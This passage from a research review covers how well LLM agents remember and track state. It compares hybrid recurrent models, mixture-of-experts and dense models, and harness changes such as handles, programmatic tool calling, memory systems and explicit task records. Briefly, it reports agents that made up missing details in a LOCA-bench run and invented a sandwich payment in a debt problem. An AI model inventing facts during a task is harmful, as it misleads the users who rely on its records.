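Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but the gain was only 6 points when both models used the same method. The other 8 came from DroPE, which removes the signals that mark each token's position. They suspect that DroPE suits hybrids especially well, but they give no DroPE score for Olmo 3. The layers they replaced in the transformer could also attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, so the test does not show how the hybrid compares with a transformer that has full attention in every layer.

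Companies have mostly adopted hybrids to save memory and time. A common kind of attention layer needs 128 megabytes to store the context of a 32,000-token text, and more for longer texts. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid needs about 1 megabyte for a text of any length. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), which converts trained transformers into hybrids, cuts context memory to about a quarter at 128,000 tokens and describes efficiency as the reason for building hybrids.

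NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Most of its sequence layers are Mamba-2 layers, and a few attention layers let it look back over the whole text. NVIDIA says that it generates text up to 2.2 times as fast as GPT-OSS-120B and 7.5 times as fast as Qwen3.5-122B, with comparable accuracy. These figures do not isolate the benefit of recurrence, because Nemotron also predicts several tokens at once and has a new mixture-of-experts design. In addition, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-122B in a less compact number format, and that model is also a hybrid.

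NVIDIA does report gains in software engineering, command-line work and tool use, but the comparison is with Nemotron 3 Nano, an earlier and smaller hybrid. It attributes the gains to more agent training data and a wider range of reinforcement learning tasks. The design gives no reason to expect better tracking of shuffles. Mamba-2 can multiply its state only by positive factors, the same restriction that prevents recurrent layers from tracking whether a light switch is on or off, so any such ability would have to come from the attention layers.

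Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and the Qwen 3.5 family also use Gated DeltaNet or a close relative without negative eigenvalues. Recurrence may have helped Qwen3-Next do well on Sinha and colleagues' running totals, since a memory that adds numbers needs no negative eigenvalue, but that result is not evidence that the model can follow shuffles.

The 38 models that Wang and colleagues tested in ContractBench included the Qwen 3.5 family, so some of the networks that failed multi-turn recall were already hybrids with recurrent layers. Adding recurrence, at least in this form, did not solve the problem, as the theory would predict for a copying task. The same models also failed the event-sourcing task, which is closer to state tracking, but their recurrent layers lack negative eigenvalues.

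### The missing trial on agent tasks

No published trial appears to test a changed network and a matched transformer on the same agent benchmark. The existing evidence consists of controlled comparisons on synthetic tasks and general language tests, and agent scores for finished products that differ from their rivals in data, size and training. Kimi K3, the best model at keeping notes in DyadMem, is an example of the latter. It appears to use KDA, since Siems and colleagues had the idea for Complex KDA after reading the Kimi K3 report. If so, a hybrid leads that benchmark, but its score doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contributed. Companies may have run matched trials privately, because they would need them to decide whether a hybrid was worth its cost.

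The two Olmo models are well suited to a public trial because anyone can download them, they have about the same number of parameters, and the researchers have applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid. An experimenter could run both in one harness on logs of bookings and on web addresses of different lengths. If the theory matters in practice, the hybrid should do better on tangled logs when it has to answer immediately, and neither should have a clear advantage in copying addresses. Letting both models write out their reasoning would show how much of the difference remains. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that a transformer must write more intermediate text than a hybrid on certain tasks, which gives reason to expect some difference to remain, at least in how much text the models write.

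Logs in which a variable simply takes a new value are worth testing separately. When β is 1, DeltaNet replaces the value stored under a key with the new one, which is what an agent needs when a notice moves the conference to another day. Today's hybrids can do this in principle, so they might return outdated values less often than a transformer even though they cannot follow shuffles. Their fixed-size memory could also make them less accurate, because different keys can interfere with each other once it holds many facts.

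The main risk in using the Olmo models is that both are weak 7B models and might give up early, as the 4B Qwen 3.5 model did in ContractBench, in which case the experiment would not test memory. It may be better to start with a stronger model that already works as an agent, convert some of its attention layers or add a feedback path, and give an unmodified copy the same extra training.

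## Comparisons of mixture-of-experts and dense models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models change how a network processes each token after attention has gathered information, whereas hybrids change how it carries information along a text. Developers adopted the MoE design to build larger models without increasing the computation per token, so it is an architectural change made mainly for scale. The design matters here because Wang and colleagues cite an MoE model's score as evidence that some failures are architectural.

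### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

After attention, an ordinary transformer layer processes each token separately with a feed-forward network. An MoE layer replaces that single network with many parallel ones, called experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, set out the standard procedure for a token whose internal representation is x, a list of numbers:

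1. The router computes a score for every expert, s = W·x + b, where training has set the numbers in W and b.
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and runs only those.
3. It converts the k scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds the experts' outputs in those proportions.

In symbols, the weight of expert i and the output of the layer are:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

h = Σᵢ gᵢ·Eᵢ(x)

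Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and both sums cover only the chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2, only the first two run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The next token may go to a different pair, and each MoE layer has its own router.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them for each token, so it uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time. The router can choose those 8 experts in about 1.4 trillion ways, so the quality of its choices can vary widely.

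Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers don't change attention, which finds an old web address or booking in the context. Experts process one token's representation at a time, so an MoE layer adds no new way to retrieve information from earlier tokens. It probably doesn't remove the depth limit on tracking shuffles either, because picking the highest-scoring experts is a simple comparison that a fixed number of layers can compute. But experts can affect recall indirectly, because their output influences what attention retrieves in later layers.

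### The seven-point gap in ContractBench

Wang and colleagues call the similar scores of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Claude Opus 4.6 "architectural universality" and count them as a sign of a limit that all models share. This argument requires the two models to have different architectures, but Claude's is undisclosed. If Claude is also an MoE model, the comparison is between two networks of the same kind. If it is dense, two different designs reached nearly the same score, which gives little reason to expect another design to do much better.

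The gap of seven runs out of 99 is also too small to support much of a conclusion. Both models failed every run of the same seven of the 33 tasks and passed each of the other 26 at least once. On those 26, Claude failed one run of 78 and Qwen failed eight.

These shared failures are better evidence of a common limit than the two totals, but other models passed three of the seven tasks at least once: the saga task, the one about cancelling login tokens and one about spacing out retries. Every model scored zero on the other four, and the Qwen model's design adds nothing to the evidence from those tasks.

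### The closest pairs

Comparing MoE and dense models from the same developer removes some of the differences. ContractBench includes such models from three developers.

| Developer | Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma-4-E4B | Dense | about 4B | about 4B | 17.2% |
| Google | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | MoE | 26B | 4B | 38.4% |
| Google | Gemma-4-31B | Dense | 31B | 31B | 37.4% |
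| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 27B | 27B | 64.6% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | MoE | 397B | 17B | 70.7% |
| Mistral | Ministral-3-14B | Dense | 14B | 14B | 28.3% |
| Mistral | Mistral-Small-4 | MoE | 119B | 6.5B | 42.4% |

The Gemma models allow the closest comparison. The MoE model passed more than twice as many runs as the dense model with the same number of active parameters, and one more run than the dense model with roughly the same total. Among these three models, the score therefore follows total parameters rather than active parameters. The MoE models from Alibaba and Mistral also scored higher than dense models with more active parameters.

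Each pair still differs in more than architecture. The 26B Gemma MoE model is a sixth smaller than the dense 31B model. Wang and colleagues ran the 26B model on a commercial service but ran the E4B model through Ollama, a program for running models locally, often in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy. They list two different services for the 31B model. The Qwen MoE model has nearly 15 times as many parameters as its dense counterpart, so size alone could explain its six-point lead. The two Mistral models belong to separate product lines. None of the developers has published enough to show whether the paired models had the same training data or post-training.

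The hardest recall task also doesn't distinguish the models in each pair, because every model scored zero on it. Total size predicted performance less well in DyadMem, where two of the Qwen MoE models did worse than smaller dense models.

### Finding a file that crashes a program

In a better-controlled comparison, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (November 2026), García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues gave agents a program's source code and a description of a security flaw. To succeed, an agent had to build a file that crashed the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. All the models ran on the same graphics card and in the same harness, with a two-hour limit per run. Each model attempted ten tasks three times.

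The study includes a dense 27B model and a 35B-A3B MoE model from each of Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. For Qwen 3.5, it also includes versions that store numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The last two columns cover the four hardest tasks.

| Version | Solved, all tasks (of 30) | Solved, hard tasks (of 12) | Median time, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 16-bit | Dense 18, MoE 14 | Dense 1, MoE 1 | Dense 46 min, MoE 9 min |
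| Qwen 3.5, 8-bit | Dense 17, MoE 18 | Dense 1, MoE 2 | Dense 25 min, MoE 6 min |
| Qwen 3.5, 4-bit | Dense 19, MoE 15 | Dense 2, MoE 0 | Dense 26 min, MoE 14 min |
| Qwen 3.6, 16-bit | Dense 21, MoE 21 | Dense 4, MoE 4 | Dense 75 min, MoE 10 min |

At full precision, the two designs solved the same number of hard runs in both generations, and the MoE models were five to seven times as fast. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the choice of architecture affects cost but not capability. That is a reasonable summary of the hard tasks, but the sample is too small to rule out a large difference, since four successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 14% to 61%. Across all ten tasks, the dense models solved 75 of 120 runs and the MoE models 68, a difference that could easily be chance.

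The time limit may also have hidden an advantage for the dense models. The dense Qwen 3.6 model ran out of time in five of its 12 hard runs and the MoE model in one, and no run in the study that reached the limit succeeded. The dense model might have solved more with four or five hours. The MoE models also used more tokens per solved run. On the hard tasks, Qwen 3.6 used 67 million in its MoE version and 32 million in its dense version.

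The models in each pair differ in size as well as design. The MoE model has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, while the dense model uses all of its 27 billion. The tasks also depend more on building an exact file than on remembering earlier messages. Speed is a good reason to prefer the MoE model for an agent that runs on the user's own computer, but the result provides little evidence about recall.

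### Matching size, data and computing power

Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared mixture-of-experts (MoE) and dense models with the same total size and training compute. They trained nearly 200 models of about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 of about 7 billion from scratch. An MoE model needs less computation per token, so it can be trained on more text with the same compute, 4.6 times as much at the best setting.

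One study measured how many bits mixture-of-experts (MoE) and dense models needed to predict each character of unfamiliar text. At 2 billion parameters, MoE models did better than the dense model if they used between about 15% and 48% of their parameters for each token. They did best at 20%, where they needed 0.0064 fewer bits per character. But a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute needed 0.0049 fewer bits per character than the best MoE model, so switching to MoE helped less than doubling the training compute.

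Li and colleagues also equalized the amount of data by training the MoE models on the same text several times. These models still predicted text better than the dense models, but the repetition reduced their knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 7B MoE model scored 24.6% after training on repeated text and 32.9% after training on fresh text. A dense model with almost twice the computing power scored 31.3%.

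Most of the MoE models that agents use are much sparser than the best setting in this study. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, and the 35B-A3B models use about 9%. If the findings carry over to larger models, a dense network of the same total size would beat these MoE models. Running a dense network with 397 billion parameters would be very expensive, though, so developers usually compare models that cost about the same to run. MoE models look better on that basis because they fit in more parameters, which is a form of scale. Li and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but not recall over many turns.

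### Experts that help a model follow its context

The choice of experts can affect how well a model uses what it has just read. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong et al., 2025) looked for experts that specialize in this. It trained the routers of four open MoE models on questions about a supplied passage and froze everything else, so any improvement had to come from choosing different experts.

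One test, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a passage with a different name or date, so a model has to follow the passage even if it learned something else in training. After retraining, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 28% to 76% for OLMoE, a 7B model, and from 27% to 82% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a 16B model. OLMoE's score fell sharply when the researchers switched off the experts that the new routers favored, and fell less when they switched off the same number of experts that the original routers favored. The retrained models also paid more attention to the passage, and to the answer within it, in their middle and later layers. The attention parameters were unchanged, but attention received different input from the experts.

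The size of these gains probably overstates how badly the original routers worked. An exact match requires the right words and nothing else, and the untrained models may often have given longer answers. On one set of questions, OLMoE got 27% of answers exactly right but scored 49% on a looser measure of overlapping words. Training could have taught the routers to choose experts that lead to short answers, and this would carry over to the other test sets. The changes in attention are better evidence that the models also made better use of the text they were given.

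The experiment used single questions about short passages that conflicted with the model's training, whereas an agent that books a train for the wrong day has usually seen both dates in its context. The experiment still shows that post-training can change how an MoE model uses its context without changing the model's size or architecture.

Researchers disagree about how much experts specialize. Developers usually train a router to spread tokens fairly evenly so that no expert goes unused. Bai and colleagues argue that this hides specialization and stops routers from picking the most useful experts. Li and colleagues write that nobody has clearly observed specialization, even in leading models. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a router's choices depend strongly on the meaning of the surrounding text.

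### Tokens that go to the wrong experts

Yoon and colleagues tested routers more directly by checking whether other experts would have done better. They replayed correct solutions to hard mathematics problems through the model one token at a time. At each token, they compared the router's choice of experts with 32 alternative sets of the same size, measuring the probability the model assigned to the actual next token with each set.

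For most tokens, the choice of experts hardly mattered. About 79% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B were easy, meaning that the alternative sets of experts gave the right token an average probability above 90%. Another 7% were hard, with an average of 50% or less. On these, the router's choice gave the right token a probability of 40%, while the best of the 33 sets gave it 61%. The router chose the best set for 0.8% of hard tokens, compared with about 3% for a random pick. Three other MoE models showed the same general pattern.

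The 20-point gap partly reflects hindsight. The highest of 33 varying results will always look better than a typical one, and the researchers could identify it only because they already knew the next token. They acknowledge that the model may have chosen some of those tokens by luck.

Their explanation for the misrouting is convincing, though. During training, the model learns only from the experts it ran. If a token goes to experts 3 and 17, nothing in the training signal shows that expert 40 would have been better. The rule that spreads tokens evenly does not help, because it is based on how busy each expert is, not how well it would have handled the token.

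The researchers then retrained only the router in the final layer, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better choices. Two models solved slightly more math competition problems. But the gap on hard tokens did not shrink, and the new router still picked the best option less often than random selection would. Yoon and colleagues treat the gain as a sign that better routing is possible, not as a finished method. They tested reasoning, so it is an open question whether routers also choose badly when a model copies a web address or looks up a booking.

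### Routers that see more of the context

An ordinary mixture-of-experts router chooses experts using only the current token's representation in the current layer. Attention has already mixed some context into that representation, but Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* that the router needs more. Their design, MCF-MoE, first blends the token with the most similar of the tokens just before it. It then uses the result to look up how earlier layers represented the text so far, and the router scores the experts from that.

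On small models, MCF-MoE predicted Wikipedia text better than both a standard MoE model and a dense model. It scored 1.126 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.307 for the standard MoE model and 1.166 for the dense model, and it had a third fewer parameters than the dense model. Removing either of its two sources of context made its predictions worse.

The result from a model with 16 billion parameters should matter most, but it is hard to believe. MCF-MoE needed 1.099 bits per character and the standard MoE model 5.294. Random guessing among 26 letters and a space needs only about 4.75 bits, so the standard model had apparently learned almost nothing, and outperforming it shows little. The texts were at most 512 tokens long, perhaps an eighth of the length of the web address in ContractBench, and the experiments did not involve agents.

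The routing study closest to this subject uses agents. In *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent works in phases, such as exploring a room and then heating a dish, and should use the same expert throughout a phase. Their system, PA-MoE, chooses one of four experts at each step, using the goal, the current observation and a small recurrent network that reads the last five steps. Training penalizes it for switching too often.

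PA-MoE's experts are small sets of added parameters that adjust attention in a frozen Qwen2.5 model, whereas ordinary experts, like those in the models above, replace the feed-forward network. PA-MoE could therefore affect recall directly.

PA-MoE raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on two simulated environments, from 86.1% to 93.8% in ALFWorld, a household, and from 67.4% to 82.3% in WebShop, an online store. The study also compared different ways of using the experts in ALFWorld.

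| Routing | Household tasks solved |
|---|---|
| New choice of expert for each token | 85.7% |
| One shared expert, no routing | 88.3% |
| One main expert for the whole task | 88.5% |
| New choice at each step, with a penalty for switching | 93.8% |

Routing each token separately did worse than no routing, which supports the argument for stability. Ordinary MoE models may not have this problem, because their experts learned from the start to handle separate tokens. Success fell to 89.2% without the router's short record of the agent's recent steps, so most of the gain depended on that record. Using six experts instead of four lowered success to 85.9%, so extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement.

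PA-MoE's gains were smaller with three alternatives to the main reinforcement learning method, ranging from 1.4 to 4.5 points on the small model's household score. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model solved 95.3% of household tasks with PA-MoE and 94.9% with GEPO, a reinforcement learning method that does not use these experts, so better training alone achieved nearly the same result on that benchmark. In the store, PA-MoE scored 82.8% and GEPO 80.5%, a difference that was also within the variation between training runs.

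## Experiments that change the software around the model

Other experiments leave the network alone and change only the harness. The remedy that ContractBench names, the handle, is a change of this kind.

### Short names for long strings

Wang and colleagues give the example of a download address with a 256-character signature, passed to a tool with a 200-character limit. The tool cuts off at least 56 characters of the signature, and more if the start of the address uses up some of the 200. The storage service recomputes the signature from the request it receives, gets a different result and refuses the download. With a handle, the model writes only a 13-character name such as @HANDLE:url_1, and the harness fills in the stored address when the tool runs. The harness has to do this after the length check, or the tool would still cut the address.

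The gain in accuracy could be large. A model with 99.9% accuracy per token would almost never copy the address in ContractBench's recall task perfectly, but it would write a six-token name correctly more than 99% of the time, however long the address is.

Handles leave several problems unsolved. An address can expire while the model still has a name for it, so Wang and colleagues also recommend giving the agent a machine-readable expiry time. Software can also damage an address after the model has written its call. For example, a web library may change the encoding of a symbol or reorder the parts of the address. A handle prevents this only if the harness fills in the address after those steps. The model can also choose the wrong name from a list of similar ones. If a task requires building an address from scattered pieces, the harness must be able to join stored pieces as well as fetch them.

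Wang and colleagues did not measure how much handles would help, but GPT-5.1's failure labels allow a rough estimate. If handles had prevented only its 4 "mutated token" failures, the model would have passed 52 runs instead of 48. If they had also prevented its 21 "wrong value" failures, it would have passed 73, about as many as GPT-5.2. The "wrong value" label also covers mistakes unrelated to copying, so the true figure is probably between 52 and 73.

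### Keeping results out of the context

Of the methods that have been tested, programmatic tool calling is the most similar to a handle. The model writes a short program that calls the tools and passes one tool's output to the next as a variable, so the model never has to retype that output and sees only the final result. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) compared this with five other ways of managing an agent's context.

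LOCA-bench has 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and entering them in a spreadsheet. It keeps each task the same but adds material to sources like the website and mailbox, so that reading everything relevant takes between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of runs at the shortest length and 14.7% at the longest. Some of the errors look like poor recall. In one run, the model correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

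Zeng and colleagues tried six changes to the harness at 128,000 tokens. Three shorten the context once it passes a threshold, by deleting half of the old tool calls and results, deleting the model's earlier reasoning, or replacing the history with a summary. In the other three, the harness reports the remaining context space after each tool call, gives the model files for notes, or allows programmatic tool calling. The table gives the percentage of successful runs. Each model had 75 runs per setting, so one run equals 1.3 percentage points.

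| Harness | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clears old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clears old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Summarizes the history | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Reports remaining room | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Files for notes | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Deleting and summarizing made little difference. Most of those changes shifted the result by one or two runs, and the largest, Gemini's gain from clearing its old reasoning, was five. Programmatic tool calling helped all three models, by 7 to 10 runs each, and cut the text in a run by 25 to 46%. It probably helps with more than recall. In one failed run, an agent read the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200 and concluded that none met its criteria. A program with a loop would have fetched every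 page.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models benefit more from these strategies than the open model does, which is true of the strategies that rely on the model's judgment. Notes and reports of remaining context space helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 and hurt DeepSeek. But DeepSeek gained the most from programmatic tool calling, which more than doubled its score. DeepSeek had the smallest context window, at 130,000 tokens, and the harness dropped the oldest text whenever the window overflowed, so it had the most to gain from keeping tool results out of the window.

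The details of the software also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% at baseline, 40.0% with the researchers' version of programmatic tool calling, and 49.3% with Anthropic's. Its score fell to 26.7% in Anthropic's full agent framework, where it launched helper agents without the tools they needed, used up its context, and made up some of the missing details. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's version of tool calling did better because it resembles the software Claude was trained with. If so, part of the apparent gain from the software comes from post-training.

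### What the harness has to send back

When a harness clears part of the history, the model loses it unless the harness stores it elsewhere and returns it when needed. *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (Tummalapenta and Addanki, 2026) measured what happens when the harness returns nothing. In the test, a model turns an analyst's questions into database queries. The analyst might ask for Apple's revenue in 2022 and 2023, then "Which year was higher?", and then for net income in the later year. The test has 300 conversations with a total of 1,400 questions, 1,100 of which depend on an earlier one.

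With no stored history, the five models answered 67 to 73% of opening questions correctly and none of the third questions. When the harness sent the previous two turns, they answered 88 to 100% of the third questions correctly. The missing history caused the failures, since nobody could say which year was higher without knowing which company and years the analyst meant. A larger or better-trained model cannot make up for information that the harness never sends.

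The measured recovery is probably larger than it would be in real use. The benchmark lists the earlier facts each question depends on, such as the company and the year. The harness uses this list to look up the values and puts them in the prompt, with an instruction to treat them as authoritative. A real analyst's question doesn't come with such a list, so sending only the last two turns might work less well.

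Tummalapenta and Addanki then lengthened the memory window to five turns, added a search that retrieves the three most similar past turns, and finally added a handwritten hint about the database. The table gives the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly.

| Memory | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
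| Last two turns | 85.5 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 86.4 |
| Last five turns | 83.4 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 87.9 |
| Five turns and search | 82.1 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| Five turns, search and hint | 83.6 | 70.8 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 89.2 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved with every addition, and three of the five models did worse with the full system than with two turns. The effects also varied between databases. Compared with two turns, the full system raised Sonnet 4.6's score by 12.6 points on bank records and lowered it by 15.9 points on company filings. The search covers earlier conversations as well as the current one, so a question about "that company" can bring back the wrong company, which may explain some of the losses. Each test ran only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

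Model settings mattered more than the extra layers. With two turns of history, letting the Claude models reason before answering raised their scores by 5.7 to 18.9 points. On company filings, Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 points lower than the older Sonnet 4.5 with the same harness, a regression like GPT-5.1's in ContractBench.

### How memory systems lose information

Developers build memory systems for agents that need to remember more than a few turns. These systems condense each conversation, store the result, and search the store when a new question arrives. *MemFail* (Garg, Song et al., 2026) tested four of them with tasks designed to make a particular step fail. The same model, GPT-5 mini, answered every question, so that differences in the scores would come from the memory systems.

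In one task, a text states that a man called Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One of the stored notes recorded that he builds automatons and another that he keeps a motivation chart, but neither included the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, GPT-5 mini could only guess, because the memory system had dropped the threshold before the question arrived.

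Garg and colleagues then gave the memory systems stronger language models for writing and organizing the notes. Accuracy didn't improve on most tasks and sometimes fell, partly because the stronger models wrote longer notes that cluttered the context. Retrieving more notes per question helped mainly with questions whose answers were spread over several notes, such as which of the user's hats to pack for a week of mixed weather.

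The four systems also had different weaknesses. StructMem, which stores facts as a graph of linked items, followed chains of cause and effect well but failed badly at collecting separate preferences. Mem0, which stores short individual facts, had the opposite pattern. Storing every conversation word for word avoided summarization errors but made scattered facts harder to find. This method rarely beat all four systems, but it often beat at least one.

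The researchers conclude that "architectural constraints" hold these systems back, rather than the model's intelligence. By architecture they mean the design of the memory software, so the finding supports changing the harness but isn't evidence about transformers. They also did not test having a model read all the texts at once, which a current model could do because the texts in each of the five datasets come to at most about 30,000 tokens. If that worked better than any of the four memory systems, a larger context window would be the better remedy at this scale.

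The way an agent organizes its notes can matter more than how many it retrieves. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on problems that a person would solve by keeping a ledger, a family tree or a list. In one, a user living in Bali mentions some neighbors, then moves to Montreal and meets others. When asked who the user's current neighbors were, an agent named people from both places. It had stored each neighbor in a separate file and updated only the user's file after the move.

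The table compares three harnesses on the 51 longest problems, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first searches the old messages for relevant ones, the second is Mem0, and the third lets the model write and edit its own text files. Scores are percentages.

| Harness | State tracking | Family and company trees | Settling debts | User preferences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
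| Mem0 | 29 | 72 | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| The model's own files | 84 | 98 | 16 | 37 | 59 |

This is a large effect for a change of harness, and it is largest on long problems, because message search returns only ten passages and a long history may contain dozens of relevant changes. On short problems, message search did better than either memory system.

Shutova and colleagues also gave agents hints about how to organize their notes, such as listing neighbors under each city. The hints raised scores considerably, so the models could follow a good structure but often didn't think of one. In the debt problems, agents failed mainly because they recorded payments incorrectly. One agent recorded the same €18 round of drinks twice, merged two museum visits into one, and invented a €15 sandwich. It handled most messages correctly, but the histories contain hundreds of messages, and a single wrong entry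 usually makes the final settlement wrong. External memory removes the need to remember every payment, but the model still has to write each one down correctly.

With their own files and no hints, four newer models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5) averaged between 27% and 50%, all below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran the newer models only once, and some of the four categories have as few as ten problems, so the ranking is uncertain. But there is no sign yet that newer models have made the hints unnecessary.

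### An explicit record of the task

A more direct remedy for poor state tracking is a harness that records the task's current state, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the history at every step. When Rakhsha and colleagues supplied a perfect record, it helped in some games but not others. In practice, a model has to write the record itself and can make mistakes in it.

*FlowState* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who books hotel A for $200 and asks the agent to reconsider if hotel B gets cheaper. Later, B drops to $160. Switching looks cheaper, but canceling A costs $80, bringing the total to $240. An agent with the full history may overlook the fee, and one that relies on a summary may have lost it.

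FlowState stores the user's requirements, the facts found so far, the agent's decisions and its finished work as separate items, and links them to each other and to the original tool results. The prompt contains a one-line summary of each old item and the full text of only a few. At each step, the model can update the items for the current request, retrieve an old one in full, and choose its next action. If the price of hotel B changes, for example, the model can open the old booking decision and follow the link to the cancellation terms. The full text of old items stays in storage after it leaves the prompt, so it isn't lost as it would be in compaction.

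With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model throughout, FlowState raised the success rate on MemoryArena, a set of tasks with many dependent steps, by 4.55 points on average over a harness that sends the full history. Judging from the percentages, this is only 13 more completed tasks out of about 480, because both harnesses failed nearly all the shopping and travel tasks. The gain is clearer in scores that give credit for partial completion, which rose from 21.1% to 42.9% in shopping and from 3.1% to 12.6% in travel planning. In simulated customer service, the pass rate rose from 58.0% to 78.0% for an airline and from 73.7% to 81.6% for a shop. FlowState also used 43% fewer tokens on MemoryArena and 41% fewer on customer service.

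No shopping or travel task succeeded when fixed rules built the items at the end of each subtask, instead of the model writing them as it worked. Showing the model every old item in full raised the partial score for shopping slightly, from 42.9% to 44.7%, but used more than twice as many tokens. Opening old items on request therefore seems to reduce token use more than it improves decisions, at least in shopping. An earlier method that rewrites a single compact record at every step did no better than the full history on most of these tasks, so keeping a record is not enough by itself.

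*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) puts more effort into checking the record. Its system, PoS, lists the relevant objects, their states and the relations between them, what the agent still has to find out, and what it still has to do. After each action, the model proposes an update, and a second call to the same model looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, or a claim that conflicts with the latest observation. The agent then revises the update before saving it.

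PoS also detects when an agent has stopped making progress. Over a window of recent steps, it calculates:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open questions or of open tasks that stayed open throughout the window, whichever is larger. S is the share of steps that made no progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurred. If every open task stayed open, 8 of the last 10 steps made no progress, and half the situations were repeats, H is 1 − 1 × 0.8, or 0.2. When H falls to a set threshold, the harness adds an instruction, such as not to repeat the failed action. The table gives success rates with the raw history and with PoS. The first row is the simulated household, the third is finding faults in online services, and the last is medical diagnosis.

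| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 → 88.8 | 81.3 → 94.0 | 93.3 → 97.0 |
| LOCA-bench | 43.6 → 56.4 | 69.7 → 74.3 | 62.9 → 70.9 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 → 38.8 | 36.9 → 51.5 | 32.0 → 49.5 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 → 45.0 | 49.2 → 54.8 | 46.9 → 52.2 |

Much of the gain comes from the check on updates. Without it, the three models scored 44.6%, 67.4% and 62.7% on LOCA-bench, almost the same as with the raw history or slightly worse. An unchecked record written by the model may therefore not help at all on some tasks. The duplicate payments and invented sandwich in the debt problems are consistent with this.

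On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the improvement took about five times as many tokens. An average case used 356,000 with the raw history and 1.8 million with PoS. The part of the system that chooses actions used fewer tokens than before, but writing and checking the record used over 1.5 million. Luo and colleagues did not report how well a plain agent does with the same number of tokens, for example by making five attempts and choosing among them. FlowState's savings show that keeping a record need not use so many tokens, though the two systems have not been compared on the same tasks.

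### When the harness makes little difference

Luo and colleagues also tested four existing ways of managing context, with much less encouraging results. On LOCA-bench, a method called PACE, which keeps more or less detail from each past step according to its predicted relevance, scored 17.3% with Qwen3.7-Plus, compared with 43.6% for the raw history. On medical diagnosis with GLM-5.3, none of the four beat the raw history. Luo and colleagues suggest that models with strong long-context abilities lose more from the missing details than they gain from a shorter prompt.

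Shi and colleagues' comparison of general-purpose harnesses supports the same conclusion, since the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. Switching from one popular agent framework to another will probably not make up for a poor model.

Simple checks on an agent's actions also bring modest gains. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 office and customer service scenarios, and the best combination of model and framework scored 74.8%. Stronger models mostly failed by leaving out a necessary step, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. The researchers added software that checks each tool call before it runs, looking for missing or invalid details, skipped tools and redundant calls. It can block the call or send back a correction.

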